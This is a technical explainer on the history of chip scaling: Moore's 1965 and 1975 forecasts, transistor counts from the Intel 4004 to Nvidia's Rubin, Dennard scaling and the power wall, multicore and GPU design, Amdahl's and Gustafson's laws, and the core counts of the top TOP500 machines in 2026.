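A simplified model, which is not Moore's own, shows how a minimum arises. Suppose that any chip costs one dollar to make and package, and that each component has a 1 in 50 chance of a defect that ruins the chip. The fraction of chips with n components that work is then roughly e^(−n/50), so the cost per component in a working chip is

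cost = e^(n/50) / n dollars.

With 10 components per chip, each component costs 12 cents. The cost per component falls to a minimum of 5.4 cents at exactly 50 components, then rises to 27 cents at 200 because so few of the chips work. If better manufacturing reduces the chance of a defect to 1 in 1,000, the minimum moves to 1,000 components per chip, and each component costs a twentieth of the earlier minimum. A manufacturer that improves its process therefore has a reason to put more components on each chip, even if no customer has asked for a more complex one.

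In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965. The number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for that to change for at least ten more years, which would bring it to 65,000 in 1975.

Moore based the forecast on little evidence. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew the line through five points from 1959 to 1964. He then extended it eleven years, to 1975. The first point seems to have been a single transistor rather than an integrated circuit, since Moore later measured the growth from Fairchild's first planar transistor of 1959. One component that doubles every year from 1959 becomes 64 in 1965 and 65,536 in 1975, which matches the forecast, while ten doublings from 50 would give only 51,200.

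Moore checked whether a chip with 65,000 components was physically possible. Manufacturers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 per square inch, so 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. Wafers were already an inch or more across. Heat did not look like an obstacle, because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component. Moore was less sure about design costs. A large circuit would pay only if a company could sell many identical copies or find a cheaper way to design each new one.

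### The revision of 1975

Ten years later, Moore had left Fairchild to co-found Intel. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that complexity had continued to double about every year, as he had forecast, and that the cost per function had fallen several thousandfold. The newest point on his chart was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits as small packets of charge. The chip falls on the trend line, at about 65,000 components, only if each bit is counted as four components.

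The two graphs also measured different quantities. The 1965 graph showed the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, while the 1975 graph showed the number in the most complex circuits on the market. The two can move together, but later versions of Moore's law mostly follow the second.

Moore then divided the growth since 1959 into its causes. The factors below are Moore's, and the doublings and doubling times follow from them.

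| Cause of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Better circuits and devices | about 100 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| All three together | about 64,000 | 16 | 1.0 |

The largest contribution came from what Moore called "device and circuit cleverness". Early chips used much of their area for wiring and for gaps that isolated components, and designers gradually filled that space with more components. But the memory chip of 1975 was already packed nearly as tightly as its lines allowed, so Moore expected no more than another factor of four from this source.

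The other two causes showed no sign of slowing. The defects that limited chip size were not fundamental, so manufacturers could keep reducing them as long as it was profitable. Lines could shrink from 5 micrometres to 1 before any basic problem was likely. Larger chips and finer lines had together produced 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore suggested that the pace would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

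This second forecast was better reasoned than the first because it drew on the causes of growth as well as a trend line. It was still a little optimistic in the short run, as Moore expected circuits with several million components within ten years. Toshiba had a memory chip with nearly 1.6 million transistors in 1984, but Intel's 80386 processor had 275,000 in 1985, and Intel's processors did not reach a million until 1989.

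Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, gave Moore's law its name. The often-quoted doubling time of eighteen months comes from David House, an Intel executive, rather than from either paper. House was estimating the growth of chip performance.

### From 2,250 transistors to 336 billion

The Intel 4004, released in 1971, was the first processor sold as a single chip. It had 2,250 transistors, which Intel rounds to 2,300. Nvidia's Rubin graphics processor, announced on 5 January 2026, has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). The counts in this table include memory on the processor chip but exclude separate memory chips.

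| Year | Processor | Transistors | Silicon area in mm² | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,250 | 12 | 188 |
| 1978 | Intel 8086 | 29,000 | 33 | 880 |
| 1989 | Intel 80486 | 1.18 million | 173 | 6,800 |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | 217 | 194,000 |
| 2010 | Intel Xeon (Nehalem-EX) | 2.3 billion | 684 | 3.4 million |
| 2020 | Nvidia GA100 | 54.2 billion | 826 | 66 million |
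| 2026 | Nvidia Rubin | 336 billion | about 1,600 | about 210 million |

From the 4004 to Rubin, the count grew by a factor of 336 billion / 2,250, or about 149 million. The doubling time over those 55 years is

T = 55 × ln 2 / ln(149,000,000) = 55 × 0.693 / 18.82 = 2.03 years.

The growth was also fairly steady. The same formula gives a doubling time of 2.0 years for 1971 to 1989, 1.9 years for 1989 to 2010, and 2.2 years for 2010 to 2026. Few technology forecasts hold this well for half a century, although chip companies helped this one come true by planning their products around it.

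Comparing the 4004 with Rubin somewhat overstates the trend, because Intel designed the 4004 for a desktop calculator, while Rubin is a very large and expensive part for data centres. A fairer comparison might be with a phone chip such as Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 of 2025, which has 24 billion transistors. From the 4004 to the Snapdragon, the transistor count doubled every 2.3 years on average. Over 55 years, growth at that rate gives about a tenth as many transistors as growth at the rate from the 4004 to Rubin.

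### Density and silicon area

Nvidia does not publish the area of Rubin's silicon, which is needed to work out how much of the growth in transistor count came from higher density and how much from larger area. The company says only that the processor has two "reticle limited" dies. A die is a single piece cut from a wafer, and the reticle is the mask that carries the circuit pattern. The machine that projects the pattern can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, at a time. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each die at around 800 square millimetres, which is plausible because Nvidia's largest dies of 2017, 2020 and 2022 all measured between 814 and 826 square millimetres.

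Two such dies have an area of about 1,600 square millimetres, 133 times that of the 4004. Their 336 billion transistors average 210 million per square millimetre, 1.12 million times the 4004's density. Multiplying the two ratios gives the 149-million-fold increase in transistor count.

The package also contains two small input and output chiplets, whose size Nvidia does not give, and the 336 billion transistors may include theirs. If the chiplets added 200 square millimetres, the area would have grown 150-fold and the density almost exactly a millionfold. So density has grown about a millionfold and area somewhat over a hundredfold, with or without the chiplets.

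Density grew by a factor of 1.12 million, which is 20.1 doublings, or one about every 2.7 years. Area accounts for the other 7.1 doublings, one every 7.8 years. Density growth alone would have turned the 4004's 2,250 transistors into about 2.5 billion by 2026, less than a hundredth of Rubin's count. The two-year doubling is therefore a considerable overestimate of how fast transistors shrank.

The two contributions also affect cost differently. Each wafer costs money to process, so a denser chip gives the buyer more transistors for a similar amount of processed silicon. A larger chip uses more silicon and also wastes more, because a defect is more likely to fall on a large die than on a small one.

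Single dies grew from 12 square millimetres to roughly 800, close to the largest field that the projection machine can expose. Nvidia then began to join two dies in one package, which doubled the total area. If only one Rubin die is counted instead of the whole package, it has at most 168 billion transistors, and the doubling time since 2010 rises from 2.2 years to 2.6. Joining dies therefore makes the recent slowdown in miniaturisation less visible in the headline counts.

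### What counts as one chip

Joining dies makes it less clear what to count as one chip. Rubin's two dies work as one processor over a fast link, so it is reasonable to add their transistors together, but the choice is partly a matter of naming. According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), Nvidia first named its Rubin cabinet for 144 GPUs, counting every die, and then renamed the same hardware for 72, counting every package.

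Future transistor counts also depend on how many dies go into a package. Nvidia had shown a version of Rubin, called Rubin Ultra, with four dies in a package, which at Rubin's density would have had about 670 billion transistors. In April 2026, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a report that manufacturing plans for 2027 still assumed two. Using two dies instead of four would halve the count without changing the size of the transistors.

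Cerebras, an American company, makes a single chip from a whole wafer instead of cutting it into many. Its Wafer Scale Engine 2 has 2.6 trillion transistors on a square of silicon 21.5 centimetres on a side. The machine that prints it exposes 84 fields one at a time, and extra wiring joins each field to its neighbours. Defects are certain on so much silicon, so the design includes spare cores and routes signals around the faulty ones.

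TSMC made Nvidia's GA100 and the Cerebras processor with the same generation of its process. The Cerebras processor has 48 times as many transistors on 56 times the area, so its density is slightly lower. Its 2024 successor, the WSE-3, has 4 trillion transistors, twelve times as many as Rubin, on nearly thirty times as much silicon. In lists of record transistor counts, the gap between these processors and ordinary chips mostly reflects their difference in size.

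Flash memory, which stores data in phones and memory cards, reaches still higher transistor counts by stacking transistors in layers. A Micron package from 2022 holds about 5.3 trillion transistors in sixteen stacked dies, each with 232 layers of memory cells. That figure is calculated by dividing the package's capacity, 16 trillion bits, by the three bits that each transistor stores.

### Memory inside and outside the count

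Even on a processor chip, most transistors may be used for memory. Processors keep copies of recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the same chip. Each bit of cache normally takes six transistors. Four form a ring of two inverters, and the other two connect the ring to the wires for reading and writing. A megabyte therefore needs about 50 million transistors. A 2004 version of Intel's Itanium 2 had 592 million transistors and a 9-megabyte cache. The cache cells alone account for 453 million transistors, about three quarters of the total.

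Cache does no arithmetic, but it makes programs faster because the processor waits less often for data. It also raises transistor density, because identical cells in a regular grid fit more tightly than irregular logic. Intel made the Pentium 4 of 2000 and the Itanium 2 of 2002 with processes of the same nominal size. The Itanium 2, which had far more cache, held 2.7 times as many transistors per square millimetre.

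Counting separate memory chips makes a bigger difference. In 1970 the MP944, a set of chips for the F-14 fighter's flight computer, had 74,442 transistors with its memory and 5,360 without. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* gives another 2.5 trillion transistors for the memory chips that share Rubin's package. Those chips hold 288 gigabytes and use one transistor per bit, which works out to 2.3 or 2.5 trillion transistors, depending on whether a gigabyte means 10^9 or 2^30 bytes. With its memory included, Rubin has about 2.8 trillion transistors, more than eight times the usual count.

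Counting memory also explains Nvidia's figure of six trillion transistors for a board with two Rubin packages and one Vera, its new general-purpose processor. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's new six trillion transistor Vera Rubin superchip for AI* questioned the figure, since even at 200 billion transistors per die the board would need thirty dies. Vera has 227 billion transistors, according to Chu and colleagues, so the three processors together have 899 billion. The two sets of package memory add 5 trillion, for a total of 5.9 trillion, about 85 percent of it memory. This total seems to leave out Vera's main memory, which can be as large as 1.5 terabytes and at that size would add at least 12 trillion transistors.

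A chip's transistor count can include transistors that are never used. HWCooling infers from Nvidia's diagrams that each Rubin die has 124 computing blocks, or 248 in the pair, while the finished product uses 224. Nvidia leaves about a tenth switched off so that it can sell dies with a few defects. Vera similarly has 91 cores on its die and uses 88. In Moore's day, one bad component usually made a chip useless, which limited how large a chip could economically be. Spare blocks loosen that limit but leave some silicon unused.

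### What the nanometre names mean

Chip makers label each generation of their manufacturing process with a length. Intel made the 4004 with a 10-micrometre process, named for the width of features on the chip. TSMC makes Rubin with a 3-nanometre process, but no important part of the transistor is 3 nanometres wide, and the distance from one gate to the next in such processes is between 45 and 50 nanometres. The names gradually stopped matching the measurements from the late 1990s onwards, as makers kept giving each generation a smaller number whether or not any dimension had shrunk that much.

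Dividing the 4004's area by its number of transistors gives each one a square 73 micrometres on a side. The same division for Rubin gives a square 69 nanometres on a side. The space for one transistor has therefore shrunk by a factor of roughly a thousand in each direction, and density has risen about a millionfold. The labels shrank from 10,000 nanometres to 3, a factor of about three thousand. If they were lengths, density would have risen by a factor of (10,000/3)², or about 11 million, roughly ten times the real increase.

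Successive process generations can have different names but nearly the same transistor density. Nvidia's largest chip of 2016 used TSMC's 16-nanometre process and had 25.1 million transistors per square millimetre. Its largest chip of 2017 used a 12-nanometre process and had 25.9 million, an increase of 3 percent. If the names were literal measurements, the increase could have been 78 percent.

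## Why processors gained cores instead of speed

For three decades, transistors became faster as they became smaller. The Intel 4004 of 1971 ran at up to 740 kilohertz and a Pentium 4 of 2002 at 3 gigahertz, according to Lawlor's *A Brief History of Computing, starting in 150 BC*. Clock rates thus rose about 4,000-fold, doubling every 2.6 years. At that pace, a 2026 processor would run at about 1,900 gigahertz. AMD's desktop processors have topped out at 5.7 gigahertz since 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz*, which also reports a rumour that the next generation will exceed 6 gigahertz. Clock rates stalled because of heat, while transistor counts kept doubling.

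### Switching power and Dennard scaling

A transistor circuit uses energy mainly when its output changes. The output wire and the transistors it feeds have a capacitance C, so they need a charge of C × V to reach the supply voltage V. When an inverter's output goes from 0 to 1, its p-type transistor lets this charge in, and the supply delivers an energy of charge times voltage, or C × V². Half of that energy becomes heat on the way. The other half stays at the output until the n-type transistor drains the charge to ground, and then it becomes heat too. A circuit that goes through this cycle f times a second therefore uses a power of

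P = C × V² × f.

Suppose C is 10^−15 farads, V is one volt and f is 3 gigahertz. The circuit then uses 3 millionths of a watt, and a billion such circuits use 3,000 watts. Real chips use far less, because most of their circuits do not switch in most cycles.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and every voltage, by the same factor k. The capacitance falls by k, and V² falls by k². The transistor also switches k times as fast, so the clock rate can rise by k. The power per transistor becomes

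(C/k) × (V/k)² × (f × k) = P/k².

Each transistor also takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit on the chip, and the power per square millimetre stays the same. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical k for one generation. With that value, a chip of the same size has twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, and uses the same power.

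### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard's rule requires the supply voltage to fall together with the threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor begins to conduct. The current through a transistor that is on depends roughly on the difference between the two voltages, so lowering only the supply voltage makes the transistor slower.

Below its threshold, however, a transistor is not completely off. Heat gives electrons a range of energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier between source and drain. Lowering the threshold lowers the barrier, and the number of electrons that cross it grows exponentially. According to the National Research Council, this leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. Thresholds used to be around 800 millivolts, where leakage was too small to matter. At 300 millivolts, leakage is 100,000 times as large,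 and it flows even when the transistor is idle.

By the 90-nanometre generation, leakage was adding noticeably to chips' total power consumption, and both voltages had nearly stopped falling. The table shows the effect of one generation of scaling with k = 1.4, first under Dennard's rule and then with the voltage fixed.

| Multiplied in one generation by | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage, same clock |
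|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capacitance of each | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock rate | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per mm² | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

If clock speed keeps rising, power per area doubles every generation, so after five generations a 100-watt chip would need 3,200 watts in the same area. Even at a constant clock speed, power rises 40 percent each generation unless the voltage falls slightly or part of the chip stays idle.

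Engineers on GreenDroid, a research project on phone processors, tested this on real manufacturing processes. Butler (2013) reproduces their result in *Dark Silicon*. The engineers considered a 40-square-millimetre chip filled with copies of one small arithmetic circuit and limited to 3 watts, about what a phone can supply. In a 90-nanometre process, 5 percent of the chip could run at full speed. In a 45-nanometre process, two generations later, 1.8 percent could. The table implies that the share would fall by a factor of four, but it fell by a factor of 2.8 because other improvements to the transistors helped a little. Engineers call the part that has to stay idle "dark silicon". A designer can instead run more of the chip at a lower clock rate.

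### When clock rates levelled off

Leakage was only part of the reason for the stall. *CPU DB*, a Stanford database of 790 processors, shows that makers had never followed Dennard's rule closely. They kept the supply at 5 volts, then the standard, until features had shrunk to about 0.6 micrometres. After that, the voltage fell only about as fast as the square root of the feature size.

Designers also raised clock rates much faster than transistors were speeding up. They did this by pipelining, which splits the work on each instruction into stages, like an assembly line. Shorter stages have fewer gates in series, so the clock can run faster. Intel's 80386 of 1985 had two stages, and the last Pentium 4s had more than thirty. According to *CPU DB*, processors would have reached only about 500 megahertz if clock rates had risen only as fast as transistor speeds.

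All this increased power use. Power per unit area rose more than 32-fold between the 80386 and the processors of 2005. Air cooling can remove about 130 watts from a chip, and that takes a massive heat sink with its own fan. So by the time leakage ended the old scaling, processors were already very close to the limit of what air could cool.

In 2004 Intel dropped a planned successor to the Pentium 4. Paul Otellini, then its president, told reporters that the company would otherwise "have run into a power wall". CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* quotes him as saying, "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W." CRN's *Intel Shifts Focus From 4GHz P4 To Dual-Core Processors* reports that Intel later also gave up a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 and moved the staff and money to dual-core processors. Intel's dual-core and quad-core chips of 2006 ran at around 2 gigahertz, well below the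 clock speeds of the chips they replaced.

### Several cores on one chip

Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core for the same power. Suppose a transistor has a supply of 1 volt and a threshold of 0.3 volts. Its current is roughly proportional to the difference, 0.7, and the charge it has to move is proportional to the supply voltage, so its speed is proportional to 0.7/1.0. Lowering the supply to 0.7 volts changes that ratio to 0.4/0.7, which makes the transistor 18 percent slower. But the energy used per switch is proportional to the square of the supply voltage, so it falls by half. Two cores at the lower voltage can therefore do 63 percent more work than one at the higher voltage, while using about 20 percent less switching power.

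Simpler cores also save power. The National Research Council compared Intel's i486 of 1989 with the Pentium 4, after removing the effect of better transistors. The Pentium 4 design was about 6 times as fast but used 23 times as much power, since much of its circuitry searched a single stream of instructions for ones it could run at the same time. Twenty-three cores as simple as the i486 would use as much power as one Pentium 4 and could do nearly four times as much work if all were busy.

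*Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, a set of course notes from Gustavus Adolphus College, describes the choice designers faced in each generation. At first, doubling the number of transistors let a core do 1.4 times as much per cycle, and the clock also ran 1.4 times as fast, so performance doubled. Later, clock speed could no longer rise. Using the new transistors to improve the core then raised performance by a factor of only 1.4, while using them to add a second core doubled peak performance.

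Semiconductor Engineering's *A decade at the ceiling* compares a 2004 Pentium 4 with a 2014 Core i7. The newer chip has only a slightly faster clock and a lower power rating, 88 watts against 115. Its transistor count is about 1.4 billion, against 125 million, which provides four cores and a built-in graphics processor. AMD's Venice, a 2026 server processor, has up to 256 cores and 203 billion transistors (Mujtaba, 2026, *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core*). That is about 1,600 times as many transistors as the Pentium 4, not counting separate memory chips. The number of cores accounts for a factor of 256, and larger cores, cache and connections account for the remaining factor of about 6. Venice's top clock rate, a little over 5 gigahertz, is less than 50% higher than the Pentium 4's.

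Programs no longer got faster on their own. A program written as one stream of instructions uses only one core, however many the chip has. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that gains in processors' speed on single tasks slowed around 2005, about ten years before gains in their total output on many tasks did.

### Thousands of arithmetic units

Graphics processors went much further in the same direction. A game has to compute the colour of millions of pixels, many times a second, with nearly the same short program for each. Each pixel can be computed without waiting for the others, so a chip can work on thousands at once.

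Much of a CPU core's silicon and energy goes into fetching instructions, decoding them and predicting which will come next. In a GPU, groups of threads share this work. One control circuit typically issues each instruction to a group of 32 threads, and the arithmetic units carry it out on every thread's data together. The chip keeps many groups ready. When one is waiting for data from memory, the units work on another, so a GPU needs less cache than a CPU to stay busy.

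Nvidia's V100 of 2017 has 5,120 arithmetic units for 32-bit numbers. Each can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so at 1.53 gigahertz the chip can do 15.7 trillion operations a second. Sun, Agostini and colleagues compared 4,031 processors in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) and found that GPUs were generally about ten times as fast as CPUs at such arithmetic. Their figures are theoretical peaks, which programs rarely reach. The gap was narrowing because CPU makers were adding cores and giving each one instructions that act on several numbers at once. One Intel server processor had more than half the V100's peak.

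Sharing instructions works badly when different data need different operations. If half the threads in a group take one branch of a program and half take the other, the group runs both branches in turn, with half its units idle during each. If one thread needs a long calculation, the other 31 wait for it.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Some steps of a program have to wait for earlier ones, however many cores a machine has. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this point in 1967. His paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* observes that about 40 percent of the instructions in production programs were "housekeeping", such as managing data, which seemed inherently sequential. He thought a specialised system might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Parallel hardware could therefore speed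 up a program by five to seven times at most.

Amdahl's paper contains no formula, but the one that now carries his name follows directly. Let the whole job take one unit of time on a single core, and let s be the share that must run in sequence. With N cores, the sequential part still takes s, and the rest takes (1 − s)/N. The speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

LineShine has 13,789,440 cores. If one millionth of the work must run in sequence, s is 10^−6 and (1 − s)/N is 7.25 × 10^−8. The sum is 1.0725 × 10^−6, so the speed-up is about 932,000, or 7 percent of the ideal, and the cores are idle on average for more than nine tenths of the run.

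| Sequential share of the work | Speed-up on 13,789,440 cores | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.0007 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.007 percent |
| 1 in a million | 932,000 | 7 percent |
| 1 in 100 million | 12.1 million | 88 percent |

Twenty-one years later, John Gustafson at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors and three scientific programs whose sequential share was 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of about 110 to 200 for these shares, but *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reports speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

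The difference lies in what stays fixed. Amdahl's formula assumes the same problem on every machine. Gustafson pointed out that people with a bigger machine usually run a bigger problem, for example with a finer grid, and keep the running time about the same. Loading the program and similar sequential work hardly grow with the problem, while the parallel part grows with the number of processors. So Gustafson measured the sequential share, s′, on the parallel machine. If the run takes one unit of time there, a single processor would need s′ for the sequential part and N × (1 − s′) for the rest. The speed-up is

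s′ + N × (1 − s′).

For 1,024 processors and a share of 0.4 percent, that gives 1,020. For LineShine and a share of one millionth, it gives 13,789,426, almost exactly the ideal.

The two formulas are consistent because s and s′ are shares of different totals. One millionth of the running time on LineShine is about 7 × 10^−14 of the work a single core would have to do, and Amdahl's formula gives the same speed-up with that value. Gustafson's argument is that people use computers for problems large enough to make s tiny. The one-processor run in his comparison is hypothetical.

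Amdahl's version applies when the problem has a fixed size and the goal is to solve it sooner, as when someone is waiting for a program to respond. Gustafson's applies when solving a larger problem is more useful. The TOP500's Linpack test fits Gustafson's version because testers can choose a system of equations as large as suits each machine.

Many simulations fall in between. If a weather model halves its grid spacing in all three dimensions, it has eight times as many points, which eight times as many cores can share. But a finer grid generally also needs shorter time steps because, as Amdahl's paper mentions, an effect should not travel past the neighbouring points within one step. The model therefore needs twice as many steps. Each can start only after the previous one finishes, so the run takes twice as long even if the cores share the work perfectly.

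Amdahl's second argument, about price, has held up less well. Data on the computers of the time suggested that performance rose with the square of cost, so a single processor with twice the hardware would be four times as fast. Two processors with a shared memory needed 2.2 times the hardware and were only about 1.8 times as fast. By the 1990s, doubling the transistors in a core made it only 40 to 50 percent faster, a pattern engineers call Pollack's rule. A second core had become a better use of the extra transistors for any work that two cores could share.

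### The cost of moving data

A core can do arithmetic only on data that have reached it, and memory has sped up much less than arithmetic. Fetching a number from separate memory chips takes roughly 100 nanoseconds. In that time, a core of the AMD server processor described earlier could do about 5,900 operations at its peak rate of 59.2 gigaflop/s. On EDSAC, the average wait for the mercury memory was only long enough to pass eight or nine numbers through the adder.

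Caches avoid many of these waits, but they take a lot of transistors. *CPU DB* uses the rule of thumb that a cache must be four times as large to miss half as often. So a designer who doubled the clock rate had to quadruple the cache to keep the core from spending a greater share of its time waiting.

Wires have also become slower relative to transistors. A wire half as wide and half as thick has four times the resistance per millimetre, while its capacitance per millimetre hardly changes. A signal then takes up to four times as long to travel a given distance, although the transistors at either end are faster. Small cores help because most of their wires are short.

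The formula for switching energy also applies to wires. A typical wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 trillionths of a farad per millimetre, so charging it to one volt takes about 0.2 trillionths of a joule per millimetre. If a 64-bit number travels 20 millimetres across a chip and a quarter of its 64 wires have to charge, which is the average for random data, the move takes 16 × 20 × 0.2, or about 64 trillionths of a joule. LineShine as a whole uses only about 19 trillionths of a joule per operation on Linpack, which would be impossible if every operation needed a new number from the far side of the chip or from another cabinet.

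A program's speed therefore depends largely on how often it reuses the data it has fetched. Adding two long lists of 64-bit numbers involves no reuse. Every addition reads 16 bytes and writes 8, so one AMD core at its peak would need 1.4 trillion bytes a second. A whole server processor of that kind gets a few hundred billion, shared among all its cores.

Multiplying two square tables of numbers, or matrices, with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, so each number is used in many operations. With n = 1,000, there are about 667 operations for every number, compared with one third of an operation for the lists. Linpack consists mostly of such multiplications. For programs that do little with each number, a better guide to speed is LineShine's result on the test limited by data movement, which is a hundredth of its Linpack result.

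### Wilkes's prediction and neural networks

In the same year as Amdahl's paper, Wilkes predicted in his Turing lecture that any revolutionary advance would have to come from parallelism, which integrated circuits were about to make cheap. He expected that a highly parallel machine would keep its hardware busy only on the kinds of problem it was designed for, so users would have to accept more specialised computers. He had seen this difficulty in ENIAC, which used only a fraction of its equipment on an average problem.

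For nearly forty years, parallel machines failed to displace conventional processors. One reason, which Wilkes had noted, was that cheaper circuits would benefit conventional processors too. Single-processor performance grew by more than 50 percent a year for sixteen years, so a parallel machine that started three times as fast lost its lead in under three years. Illiac IV, an early machine in which one instruction acted on many data items, had many successors, but the textbook chapter *Historical Perspective* sums up this line of machines under the heading "Attractive Idea, Many Attempts, No Lasting Successes".

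GPUs became the lasting success once gains in single-processor speed had slowed. Their success supports Wilkes's view of parallelism and largely supports his view of specialisation. GPUs handle branching programs poorly, and many are also slow at high-precision arithmetic. Sun and colleagues found that GPUs made for games usually had one 64-bit arithmetic unit for every 32 units that handle 32-bit numbers, while those made for science had one for every two. Some CPUs are faster than the gaming GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic.

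But GPUs were more versatile than Wilkes's argument suggests. Their designers had games in mind, but in 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language for using the same chips on other tasks. Simulations and AI programs suited them because, like graphics, they repeat the same arithmetic on many numbers. Chips built for a single application can be about a thousand times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors, according to the National Research Council, but around 2011 each new design cost $20 million to $50 million. Few applications could earn enough to cover that, but they could use GPUs, whose development game sales had already paid for.

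Wilkes was especially hopeful about two-dimensional pattern recognition, at which the computers of 1967 were "woefully inefficient". That was a good guess. In 2012 a neural network trained on two gaming GPUs won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and neural networks have since become the most important use of such chips.

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a stored weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 units has 100 million weights, each requiring one multiplication and about one addition. The multiplications don't depend on one another, and 10,000 products can be summed in 14 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on. Nearly all the units follow the same instructions, so the groups of threads in a GPU rarely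 split up. Rounding the weights also does little harm, and using 16 bits for each number instead of 64 means a chip has to move only a quarter as much data.

How much a chip reuses each weight depends on how many inputs the network handles together. At 16 bits each, the weights of this layer take up 200 million bytes. For a single input, the chip reads all of them to do 200 million operations, or one per byte, and its arithmetic units mostly wait for data. For 1,000 inputs at once, the chip multiplies two matrices and uses each byte of weights in 1,000 operations.

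Training allows this kind of reuse because the program can process many examples together. The rounds of examples must still run one after another, because each round changes the weights that the next one uses. A language model also writes an answer in sequence, since each word depends on the words before it. If it answered one user at a time, it would have to read all its weights again for every word or piece of a word. Companies that run such models therefore answer many users together, so that each weight fetched from memory is used for all of them.

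## Cores and transistors in the largest machines of 2026

LineShine does all its arithmetic on CPUs, while the next four machines in the TOP500 do nearly all of theirs on GPUs. These five are the only machines on the list that have reached one exaflop/s on Linpack. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the ranking, published detailed figures for them in June. Those figures still hold because the top ten had not changed by November (TOP500, 2026).

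| Rank | Machine | Country | Cores | HPL speed in exaflop/s | Power in megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | China | 13,789,440 | 2.198 | 42.2 |
| 2 | El Capitan | United States | 11,340,000 | 1.809 | 29.7 |
| 3 | Frontier | United States | 9,066,176 | 1.353 | 24.6 |
| 4 | Aurora | United States | 9,264,128 | 1.012 | 38.7 |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Germany | 4,801,344 | 1.000 | 15.8 |

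Aurora has slightly more cores than Frontier but is a quarter slower. JUPITER Booster nearly matches Aurora's speed with about half as many cores and two fifths of the power.

Dividing speed by power gives 63 gigaflop/s per watt for JUPITER Booster, 61 for El Capitan, 55 for Frontier, 52 for LineShine and 26 for Aurora. LineShine is only about 15 percent less efficient than El Capitan, although it has no GPUs. The most efficient machine in June was KAIROS in Toulouse, with 73 gigaflop/s per watt, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). KAIROS has the same kind of chips as JUPITER Booster but reaches only 3 petaflop/s, and small installations of a design tend to be a little more efficient than large ones.

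### What the ranking counts as a core

LineShine's total is the simplest to count because the machine has only CPU cores, 304 in each of its 45,360 processors. ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (2026) describes the cores as Arm-based, so they use the same family of instructions as most phones. The Shenzhen centre could not get American GPUs because of US export controls, according to 翁's *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (2026).

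El Capitan uses the MI300A, an AMD part that combines 24 CPU cores and a GPU in one package. The GPU has 228 compute units, which are blocks with their own control circuits and, by AMD's count, 64 arithmetic units each. The ranking adds CPU cores and compute units together, so 45,000 of these chips give

45,000 × (24 + 228) = 11,340,000 cores.

El Capitan's entry gives only the total core count and the 24 CPU cores per MI300A, but four other MI300A computers in the TOP500 lists support the sum of 252 cores per chip. Their core counts are exact multiples of 252, by factors of 13,736, 4,608, 720 and 512.

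The same method reproduces the totals for the other three machines. Frontier and Aurora consist of nodes, which are small computers that each hold several processors. JUPITER Booster uses Nvidia's GH200, which pairs a CPU with a GPU.

| Machine | Repeated part | CPU cores in each | GPU units in each | Number of parts | CPU cores in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | LX2 processor | 304 | 0 | 45,360 | 13,789,440 |
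| El Capitan | MI300A chip | 24 | 228 | 45,000 | 1,080,000 |
| Frontier | node with 1 CPU and 4 GPUs | 64 | 880 | 9,604 | 614,656 |
| Aurora | node with 2 CPUs and 6 GPUs | 104 | 768 | 10,624 | 1,104,896 |
| JUPITER Booster | GH200 | 72 | 132 | 23,536 | 1,694,592 |

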